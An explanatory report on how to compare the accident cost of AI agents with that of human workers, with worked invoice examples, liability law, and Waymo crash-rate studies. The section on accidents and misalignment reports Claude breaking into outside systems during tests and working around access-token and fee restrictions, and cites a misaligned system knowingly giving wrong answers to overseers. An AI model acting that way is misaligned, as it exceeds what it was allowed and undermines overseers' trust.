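# Net accident cost of AI agents relative to human workers doing the same tasks

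## What is the difference between gross and net accident cost?

The accident cost of AI agents is the harm they cause by mistake while working for people. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on software or the physical world, whereas a chatbot only answers. Gross accident cost is all the harm from agents' accidents. Net accident cost is that harm minus the harm people would have caused by accident in the work the agents took over.

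Take an invented case. A mail-order firm has an agent clean up its customer database every month, a job that used to belong to a technician. One month the agent deletes a table of open orders, and the firm spends $30,000 on restoring the data and compensating customers. The gross cost for the year is $30,000. But the technician had accidents too: by the firm's records, a comparable one about every second year, at around $40,000 a time, which makes $20,000 in an average year. The net cost is therefore $10,000. The firm needs the gross figure to know how much damage it has to pay for or insure against, and the net figure to know whether handing over the job left it worse off. (One accident is a thin basis for either, so a proper count works with rates over many tasks.)

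The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the "marginal risk" of an AI model as the amount by which its release raises risk above what existing models and other technologies already pose. Net accident cost is a similar subtraction, but it compares AI agents with human workers doing the same tasks.

### Accidents and misalignment

An accident is harm that an agent or a person causes by mistake while trying to do the assigned task. Accidents differ from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment risk is the risk of serious harm from misalignment.

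The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by whether the system knows it is causing harm. In its example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by confidently giving answers it knows are wrong, which human overseers fail to catch.

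The distinction between mistakes and misalignment matters because it only makes sense to subtract human accidents from agent accidents of the same kind. Human grid operators also overlook maintenance needs, so the outages they cause can be subtracted from the agent's. An agent that deliberately hid its errors would be doing something quite different from an operator's slip, and subtracting the slips from the damage would make the agent look safer than it is. The remedies also differ. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, but against misalignment they would treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. They also think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm, but by "severe" they mean harm to humanity on a significant scale, which leaves open how much the ordinary losses add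 up to.

Accidents can be hard to tell apart from misalignment in practice. Some taxonomies have no separate category for mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, classes unexpected behavior by the AI system itself as misalignment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They interpret errors that are mostly bias as misalignment, and errors that are mostly variance as closer to industrial accidents. In models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This is some evidence that failures on long tasks tend to be accidents. However, a consistent error can also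 be an accident. An agent that reads every European date as an American one, and so turns 3 April into March 4, makes the same error each time without having any aim of its own.

The classification of a case can also change later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that several break-ins by Claude into outside systems during security tests were "closer to operational failures", but concluded in September that they showed misalignment. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes milder borderline cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and it worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The known cases did minimal real-world harm. Submitting the form could well have been an accident, but getting around a fee is harder to call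 a mistake, even if Claude did it to finish an assigned task. A careful tally lists such cases separately so that readers can count them either way and see how much the total changes.

### The formula

For accidents proper, the calculation is:

**Net accident cost = (agent tasks × agent error rate × agent severity) − (replaced human tasks × human error rate × human severity)**

The part of the formula before the minus sign is the gross accident cost. It extends the usual notion of risk, which the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The formula multiplies probability and severity by the number of occasions on which the event could happen.

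*Tasks* are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. The natural unit is the invoice for an accounts department, the mile driven for cars, and the code change merged into a product for programmers. The unit has to be the same for agents and people.

*Error rate* is the share of tasks in which a mistake does harm. It excludes mistakes that somebody corrects in time.

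*Severity* is the average cost per accident, no matter who bears it, so a supplier's loss counts as much as the firm's own.

There are reasons to expect agents and people to differ in both error rate and severity. Bengio and colleagues grant that human professionals also make mistakes, but note that AI failures are hard to predict, can occur at large scale, and reach users who tend to trust confident-sounding output. People also have fewer chances to intervene before an agent causes harm. A mistake is more likely to become an accident if it is unpredictable or if a trusting user accepts it, and it can become more severe if nobody interrupts it.

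*Replaced human tasks* are only the tasks that people would otherwise have done. The net cost is the agent's gross cost minus the cost of the accidents people would have had in those tasks. Suppose an agent takes over a clerk's invoices and also processes a backlog that the firm would have left undone. Any damage it does in the backlog is part of its gross cost, but the clerk would have made no errors there to subtract, so the extra work can add to the net cost but never reduce it.

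The human error rate and severity together make up the human baseline, which depends on which people one picks for the comparison.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A firm has 1,000 invoices to process. A clerk makes a harmful error on 2% of them, and each error costs $50 on average. An agent that replaces the clerk makes a harmful error on 3%, and each costs $40 on average.

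| | Invoices | Error rate | Harmful errors | Cost per error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | $40 | $1,200 |
| Clerk | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $50 | $1,000 |

The agent's gross accident cost is $1,200, and its net cost is $200. Because the agent's average error costs less than the clerk's, its net cost would be zero at an error rate of 2.5%, which is somewhat higher than the clerk's rate.

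If the clerk's true error rate is instead 3%, with everything else unchanged, the clerk's accidents cost $1,500 and the net cost of the agent is −$300, because the switch prevents more harm than it causes. The agent still makes 30 harmful errors, and the gross cost is still $1,200. A mistake in measuring the clerk's error rate can therefore change the sign of the result as easily as a mistake in measuring the agent's, and firms that track their new agents closely may never have counted their clerks' errors.

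Average severity can also hide a rare, large error. Thirty errors averaging $40 could be 30 errors of $40 each, or 29 errors of $10 and one of $910. Both total $1,200. In the second case, a firm that audited a random 100 of the invoices would most likely find a few $10 errors, miss the large one, and estimate the gross cost at about $300. When rare accidents cause most of the harm, small samples usually understate the cost, for people as well as for agents.

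### Failed tasks, caught errors and harm

The 3% in the example is the rate of harm, and it is easy to confuse with two larger numbers. Suppose the agent gets 900 of the 1,000 invoices right at the first attempt. It cannot read the scans of another 40, so it stops and those invoices wait for cleaner copies. It enters the wrong amount or account on the remaining 60. A reviewer spots 30 of these before any money moves, and the other 30 go out as bad payments.

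This agent failed on 10% of its tasks, made errors on 6% and caused harm on 3%. Only the harm rate belongs in the formula. Someone who used the 10% from a test report with the $40 would get a gross cost of $4,000, more than three times the real one. This mistake is easy to make because benchmarks (the standard tests of AI systems) usually report how often a system completes a task, which is much easier to measure than what happens after it fails.

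A failed task can still become an accident. If one of the 40 unreadable invoices was due that day and the firm owes a late fee, the fee counts as harm.

People who keep records of AI accidents have also had to decide what counts as one. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for a public archive of reported harms from AI systems. Its editors normally exclude benchmark failures and errors that never leave testing or a private draft. They usually treat a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on as a product error, not an incident. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, there is usually nothing to record because the safeguard worked, but if a worker standing nearby has to cut the power, the editors record a near harm. Perset and Aranda instead class near misses as hazards, which they keep separate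 from incidents. A near miss adds no harm to a cost calculation, but it is useful evidence of how often harm is likely to follow.

The database is a gross record. Its editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they don't subtract the other harms that human workers would have caused. An agent's bad payment passes this test even if the clerk would have made some other bad payment the same week, because that would be a different event. The database also doesn't show how many tasks went well. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted more than 1,200 incidents in the database and warned that it over-represents attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalists' reports. For example, thirty misdirected payments of $40 would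 be unlikely to make the news.

### Why checking cost stands beside the net figure

Checking cost is the time and money spent finding and correcting errors before they do harm. Suppose the review that caught half of the agent's errors cost 50 cents an invoice, or $500 in all, while a lighter check of the clerk's work cost $150. The firm would report the $350 difference as an extra checking cost, next to the net accident cost of $200.

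The $550 sum is useful to a firm deciding whether to keep the agent, along with wages and the agent's fees, but it is a poor measure of accidents. Another agent might have a net accident cost of −$100 and need $650 of extra checking, which also adds up to $550. Accidents would cost less with this agent than they did with the clerk, whereas they cost more with the first agent. The costs of checking and accidents can also fall on different people. The firm pays the reviewer, while a supplier or customer may bear part of the loss from a bad payment.

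Keeping them separate also shows how much of a low accident cost is due to the reviewer. Without the review, all 60 errors would have gone out, and the cost would have been $2,400 gross and $1,400 net. A firm that saw only the $200 net cost might conclude that the agent was nearly as safe as the clerk and stop the reviews to save money. Its accident costs would then rise by $1,200.

Spending on checks also does not guarantee that they work. Hoffmann describes how the testing organization ETS used voice recognition software, a much simpler system than an agent, to detect people taking English tests in place of visa applicants in the United Kingdom. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have alerted anyone that something was wrong with it. The reviewers still declared more than half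 of the flagged tests invalid, and the government canceled visas and began deportations based on their decisions.

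## When should agents' accidents be set against human error, and against whose?

The case for net accounting is that a decision should be judged by what it changes. In a hypothetical hospital, staff send 50 wrong appointment letters a year, and an AI agent would send 40. Both options produce errors, so rejecting the agent because of its 40 would result in 10 more wrong letters a year than using it.

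### Harm as a comparison

The counterfactual comparative account of harm, a theory in philosophy, works the same way. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The closest possible world is the situation most like the real one except that the event is missing. On this account, a wrong letter harmed a patient overall if she would have fared better without it.

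The account gives awkward results when a second cause would have done the same damage anyway. Suppose an agent deletes a firm's customer table at noon, and a technician's faulty script would have deleted it at one o'clock. The customers are about as badly off as they would have been without the agent, so on this account the agent's deletion did them almost no overall harm. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. Hanna's reply distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in one respect that other effects may outweigh. "Almost no harm" is the right answer for someone adding up total damage, but it is less satisfying for a customer who wants to know who should pay.

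Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), objects that the account fails in most ordinary cases too, because it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. Similarly, nobody can say whether a clerk would have paid a particular invoice correctly. But calculating net accident cost requires only rates. If clerks get 2% of invoices wrong, they would have got about 20 in 1,000 wrong, whichever ones those were. The objection therefore weakens claims about individual victims more than claims about totals.

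The account compares one person's life with the same person's life in another possible world. Net accident cost adds up losses over many people and lets a loss that one person was spared cancel a loss that someone else suffered. Adding and offsetting losses across people requires the further premise that fewer or smaller losses are better no matter who bears them.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

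The best-known calculation that relies on this premise is about driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the American research organization RAND, compares two policies. One allows consumers to use driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths for each year with and without driverless cars, based on the user's assumptions. The user enters how much people would drive without driverless cars, how quickly conventional cars get safer, when and how widely driverless cars spread, and whether they lead to more travel. The user also enters how safe driverless cars are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive upgrades. The model does not predict any of these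 inputs, so the accuracy of its results depends on the accuracy of the assumptions.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven 40 years after their introduction. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives in the United States. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Consumers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

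In the long run, waiting to deploy the cars did not lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions that Kalra and Groves explored. At best, it led to about as many deaths as early deployment. The cars are 10% safer from the first day, so every human-driven mile they replace lowers the expected number of deaths. Early deployment would lead to more deaths only if something outweighed that advantage. For example, people might travel more because the cars are convenient, and about 11% more miles would be enough to offset a 10% gain in safety.

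Waiting would also do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without being in wide use. Kalra and Groves think this is implausible for cars, which improve largely by driving on new roads and in new weather. It is more plausible for some office work. A firm can run an agent on last year's invoices, compare its output with the correct payments, and fix its errors before any supplier loses money. Old records won't contain every unusual case, but where they contain most, the RAND result is a poor guide.

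A regulator applying the 10% rule would also have trouble telling whether cars met it. Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Americans had 1.12 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2015. Because deaths are so rare, test fleets would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how safe they are. Kalra nevertheless thought it sensible to allow cars judged safer than the average driver. She said one could even argue for allowing somewhat less safe cars if early use made them improve rapidly, which would mean accepting extra deaths now in the hope of preventing more later.

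Kalra qualified the model's results, telling RAND that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle developer, and said he had no influence on the report.

### Why each harm can also count in full

RAND's totals give the same weight to a death that a car causes and a death that a delay fails to prevent, which not everyone accepts. Hanna discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them. Hanna is willing to say that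 Robin suffers a small harm, but adds that the account identifies only harms, not the strength of the moral reasons against them. One can therefore accept the account and still hold that killing a pedestrian is worse than failing to save one.

Some philosophers define harm without the comparison. Rabenberg's *Harm* describes Seana Shiffrin's view that a harm is a condition that clashes badly enough with a person's will. On that view, if a patient misses an operation because of the agent's letter, the harm is no smaller because the staff used to send wrong letters too.

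A more practical reason for gross accounting is that agents often harm different people from the ones they spare. The staff's 50 wrong letters might have gone to all sorts of patients, while the agent's 40 go mostly to patients with foreign addresses. Ten fewer patients are harmed, but those with foreign addresses are worse off than before. In *The Reasonable Computer*, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott (2018) imagines self-driving cars that have fewer collisions than people overall but more collisions with white cars. He accepts the trade as long as the total falls and the collisions with white cars are not disproportionately harmful. That position is reasonable for a legislator, but people who drive white cars have grounds to object to it.

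Compensation is also owed to each person separately. If the hospital owes something to a patient who missed an operation, it still owes it even if ten other patients got the right letter.

Finally, an agent that makes fewer errors than the staff may still make errors that are easy to prevent. Suppose 15 of the agent's 40 wrong letters come from one address field that it misreads, and a programmer could fix this in an afternoon. The agent already sends 10 fewer wrong letters than the staff did, and after the fix it would send 25 fewer. If the hospital settled for doing better than the staff, 15 patients a year would keep getting wrong letters.

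### How courts treat "a human would have done worse"

Abbott describes US law as it stood in 2018. Courts apply a negligence standard to most injuries that people cause, so a person is liable if they did not act as a reasonable person would have in the same situation. Products fall under strict liability, so the supplier has to pay if the product was defective or the supplier misrepresented it, even if the supplier took care. Abbott thinks suppliers of autonomous computers are probably strictly liable for the harm those computers cause.

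Arguing that a human would have done worse helps a supplier little under either rule. In a strict liability case, the court examines the product, so a hypothetical person's errors are irrelevant. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done in that situation, and the overall human accident rate does not settle that. Courts also don't lower the standard for people of less than ordinary ability. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, the court refused the defense's request to make allowance for the defendant's below-average intelligence.

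Abbott argues that the difference between the two rules discourages safer machines. Suppose a delivery company's drivers have 20 accidents a year, 12 of them through negligence, so the company pays for 12. Driverless vans would have 15 accidents a year, but the supplier would be strictly liable for all of them and would add the cost to the price of the vans. The company would then pay for 15 accidents instead of 12, which gives it a reason to keep its drivers even though switching would prevent five accidents a year.

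Abbott proposes that a supplier who can show that a machine is probably safer on average than a person should be liable only for negligence, with the court comparing what the machine did to what a reasonable person would have done. Net accounting determines only which liability rule applies. If diagnostic software outperforms physicians overall but misses a lung cancer that a physician should have found, the supplier would probably still be liable. The safety claim also has to prove true in use. In Abbott's example, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles, but the plaintiffs show that the real figure is one per 50 million, so the court goes back to strict liability.

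Under the proposal, some victims get nothing. If a reasonable driver would have avoided nine of the vans' 15 accidents, the victims of the other six would bear their own losses, as the victims of the eight blameless human accidents did before. Abbott also mentions grants, tax breaks and credits for buyers, which could encourage safer machines without taking a claim away from anyone who gets hurt.

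Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would reverse the comparison and have courts hold people to the standard of a "reasonable computer." Suppose a driver at 40 miles per hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead, and an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet. The driver would be liable even if no human could have stopped in time, unless automation was unavailable or prohibitively expensive. *Reasonable Robots* (Abbott, 2020) argues for the negligence rule again, but judging people against machines is the more radical of the two proposals, because a person's best effort would no longer be a defense.

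### Whose errors to subtract

The choice of human baseline can decide whether the net cost is positive or negative. In an invented example, a hardware wholesaler has an agent write 10,000 catalog entries. The agent makes a harmful error, such as a wrong size, in 2% of them. Every harmful error costs $100 in returned goods, whoever makes it, so the agent's gross accident cost is $20,000.

| Baseline | Error rate | Accident cost of baseline | Net cost of agent |
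|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 2.6% | $26,000 | −$6,000 |
| Competent, sober and attentive worker | 1.8% | $18,000 | +$2,000 |
| Average worker using AI tools | 1.4% | $14,000 | +$6,000 |
| Best available agent | 1.1% | $11,000 | +$9,000 |
| Nobody does the task | 0% | $0 | +$20,000 |

The wholesaler's agent is safer than the average worker but less safe than everything else in the table. A vendor citing the first row and a critic citing the fourth would both be correct.

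The *average worker* is the natural baseline for predicting what happens when an agent replaces current staff, provided it replaces a typical mix of them. If it replaces only the night shift, the night shift's error rate is the right baseline.

However, the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that an automated car as safe as the average driver would have a crash rate somewhere between those of a drunk driver and a sober one. Using data from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers with cameras and sensors, he estimated 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles for all driving, including minor bumps. His estimate for a "model" driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, was 1,347, a third lower.

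Nearly all of that difference comes from attention. The crash rate per 100 million miles was 1,350 for attentive driving and 2,010 for sober driving, so excluding drunk drivers hardly changes the rate. Excluding them would matter much more for deaths, since drunk driving accounts for 29% of fatal crashes according to Kalra's testimony. The gap between a *competent and sober* baseline and the average therefore depends on which accidents one counts.

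Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and roads should be safer with them than without them. A car that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one could meet the second aim and fail the first. The principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In its response to the government, the accident prevention charity RoSPA warned that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

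A *worker using AI tools* is the right comparison when the firm could realistically keep its staff and give them software that catches their mistakes. As such tools spread, this baseline will become the same as the average worker, and a net cost calculated from old human error rates will be out of date. The *best available agent* matters to a firm that has decided to automate and is choosing a supplier. Abbott would eventually have courts apply a version of this baseline, for instance by judging a self-driving Audi against the stopping times of self-driving Volvos.

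If nobody would have done the task, as with the clerk's backlog of invoices, the net cost equals the gross cost. Sometimes the task would have gone undone but people would have met the same need in another way. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that robotaxis should have to compete with public transit, and cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. That comparison makes sense for a city deciding what to fund, but it is of little use to a passenger travelling at night in a place with no night bus.

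Thieme's *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* offers a related idea from philosophy. It revises the counterfactual account to prioritize "relevant alternatives," because only some of the acts open to a person bear directly on the question the situation raises. Applied to accidents, this means the baseline should be something the decision-maker could choose, or what would happen if they did nothing.

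A firm choosing between several ways of doing the same work doesn't have to settle on one baseline. It can compare their gross costs, because changing the baseline moves every option's net cost by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. In the table, the best agent has the lowest accident cost of the four ways of getting the catalog written, whichever row one subtracts. The baseline still determines whether someone can call an agent "safer than people."

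### Why people want machines to be much safer than humans

Officials who favor driverless cars often complain that the public applies a double standard. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state highway safety offices, did so in July 2026 after a study found that Waymo's robotaxis had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. In its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), chief executive Jonathan Adkins called for a standard of "progress, not perfection," saying that people had expected automated cars "to be flawless" while quietly accepting a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year.

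*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) measured how much safety people ask for, in three studies with 4,566 participants. The first was a representative US survey with 1,745 usable answers. Half of the respondents said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Both groups answered in terms of the share of accidents avoided. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which self-driving cars start saving lives in the RAND model.

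The median respondent also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Respondents who thought they drove more safely wanted more safety from a self-driving car. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, respondents were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, an example of algorithm aversion.

The first survey did not let anyone rate themselves as worse than average, so Shariff and colleagues ran a second one, with 896 usable answers, in which respondents rated themselves by percentile, such as "safer than 75% of drivers." The median respondent claimed to be at the 76th percentile. Respondents again preferred human drivers, except at the lowest safety levels, where a few enthusiasts seemed willing to ride in a self-driving car whatever its record.

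The third study was an experiment with 1,925 people on an online work platform. Half of them first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. They then rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Overconfidence may therefore be correlated with high demands on machines without causing them.

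Goodall reviews two other surveys with similar results. Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rates they would accept. The rate that half of them accepted was 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human-driven cars and 0.028, or 86% lower, for automated cars. Goodall notes that the questionnaire gave US death rates at about a quarter of their true level, which may have lowered the answers. Nees asked 504 people online how safe an automated car should be before it is allowed on public streets. The median participant wanted it to be about nine percentile points safer than they considered themselves.

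### Bias or a defensible standard?

Most respondents in the second survey put themselves in the top quarter, so some of them must be wrong. Most people can have fewer crashes than the average, though, because many drivers never crash.

But some of it is sensible. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely safe driver would gain no safety by switching to a car that is 10% better than average. They asked people what they would ride in themselves, and someone who would decline to ride in such a car can still think that worse drivers should be allowed to.

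People also demand much of this extra safety from human drivers. In the experiment, they wanted a self-driving car to be at the 79th percentile of safety on average, and a hired human driver at the 68th. The typical driver is at the 50th, so they wanted the car to be 29 points above typical and the hired driver 18 points above. Passengers seem to expect anyone who drives them for money to be better than the typical motorist, a standard close to the competent baseline in British law.

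That leaves 11 points attributable to being a machine. Doubt about the evidence could justify part of this. Random error alone is a weak reason to ask for more, since a car that looks 10% safer could be better than that as easily as worse. But the figures often come from the supplier, and Abbott notes that a supplier who has to prove its machine is safe has an incentive to misrepresent its safety. A buyer who suspects exaggeration is right to ask for a margin, which should shrink as independent data accumulate.

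Betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something meant to protect us, is harder to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe a study by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If that harm is about as bad as the disease, the second vaccine is nearly twice as safe. People who choose cars or office agents this way will sometimes pick the option that causes more accidents.

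So the public has good reasons to want more than a slight improvement on the average driver, at least while the evidence is thin, but not to wait for perfection. Adkins is right that human accidents continue during the wait, but "progress" is a low standard for a machine whose maker knows of a cheap fix and has not made it. Shariff and colleagues also point out that the surveys recorded what people said about hypothetical cars, and that people may behave differently once such cars are familiar.

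### Which figure to use for which purpose

The net accident cost relevant to deploying an agent is measured against what would otherwise happen, which is usually that the present staff do the work with the tools they have or are about to get. Even a clearly negative net accident cost does not settle the decision by itself, because deploying more agents can also add to misalignment risk, which ordinary human slips do not offset.

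A regulator who licenses agents has reason to require that they reduce accidents overall and that they perform at least as well as a competent person, as British law does for self-driving cars. The first requirement protects the public as a whole, and the second keeps a supplier from benefiting from a comparison with drunk drivers or exhausted clerks. The regulator should also check the results for each group of people and kind of task, since an agent can meet both requirements on average and still make one group worse off.

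Compensation and insurance reserves both call for gross accounting, which counts the loss in each case without subtracting losses that human workers would have caused. Abbott proposes that courts compare an agent's act with that of a reasonable person. This comparison would affect who pays for an accident, but the loss belongs in the gross total either way.

Engineers also need the gross figure, broken down by cause. The useful comparison for them is between the current agent and the same agent with a fix, which doesn't involve the human error rate.

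## What do robotaxi crash comparisons show?

Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry passengers, allow a closer comparison with human accidents than most other AI agents do. This is because people drive the same streets in the same years, police record human drivers' crashes, and US companies have had to report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government since 2021. Most of the evidence concerns the robotaxi company Waymo.

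### How to make the comparison fair

Researchers divide crashes by miles driven for both robotaxis and human drivers, then compare the two rates. Most of the work is in making the two crash counts comparable.

Comparing raw crash counts would make robotaxis look far worse than they are, because more of their minor crashes get reported. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In the crash reports behind Waymo's safety data, 41% of the collisions between vehicles or with objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by counting only crashes with a clear marker, such as an injury or a deployed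 airbag, which is objective but leaves few cases. They can also read each report and judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, which keeps more cases but is subjective.

The places and roads also have to match. People crash more often per mile in dense city districts than in quieter areas, so a national average is a poor baseline for a fleet that drives downtown. If the robotaxis stay off freeways, the human figures must exclude both freeway crashes and freeway miles.

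Blincoe and colleagues, in a federal estimate, found that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes and more than half of crashes with only property damage. Researchers can correct for this by scaling up the police count, so that 68 recorded injury crashes represent 100 real ones. Alternatively, they can leave the human count alone and exclude robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported. Doing both would correct for the same gap twice.

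Finally, the comparison has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's records show how often its own cars crash, so the human rate must also count each car in a crash. Waymo gives the US figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

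### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made such a comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that also runs crash tests. They started with the 1,692 reports that all operators of highly automated cars had filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or involved a car under manual control, and two more with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

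The three authors then read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They tried to ignore the cost of the exposed sensors and the company name on the side of the car, since neither applies to an ordinary driver. A deployed airbag always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene usually did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both to be cautious, for a total of 159, or 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo cars were in 89 of these, and 64 of those crashes happened with no human driver in the Waymo car.

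The human crash data came from police records in California, Arizona and Texas for the urban areas and years in which Waymo had operated, excluding freeways. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the counts, runs from 60% to 75% lower.

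At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes. The gross count is 64, so the net count is 64 − 203 = −139. These are crash counts, not dollar amounts, so they give only part of a net accident cost.

The pooled human rate has a small flaw for this purpose. Los Angeles supplies 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Applying each city's human rate to the miles that Waymo drove there gives a better estimate:

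| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference in rate | Expected human crashes | Net crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 131 | −100 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 38 | −13 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 21 | −15 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 3.84 | −67% | 192 | −128 |

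The Austin result is very weak evidence, because one fewer crash would have put Waymo 48% below the human rate there. Phoenix matters much more, as it accounts for 100 of the 128 avoided crashes. Arizona drivers have to report crashes with $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in the other two states, so the Phoenix police records may include human crashes too minor to count elsewhere. Without Phoenix, Waymo still had 46% fewer crashes than expected for human drivers (33 compared with about 61). The gap is wider for injury crashes, which don't depend on a damage threshold. Waymo had 14, compared with about 74 expected, and its rate was 81% below the human rate in Phoenix and 76% below it in San Francisco.

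### How much depends on the researchers' judgment

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes in the sample. Counting all 372 gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases gives 0.5, 88% below it. Whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than the human rate therefore depends on a subjective decision about which crashes were reportable, though that decision would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. About 203 of the 372 crashes (55%) would have had to be reportable for Waymo to reach the human rate, and the researchers put the share at 17%, including "maybe" cases.

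Teoh and colleagues also checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They infer that they probably counted too many crashes as reportable. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is a lot of crashes. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, not 64, and the reduction shrinks from 68% to about 59%. That second figure may be too low, because police might get involved in a minor robotaxi crash that they would ignore between two ordinary cars.

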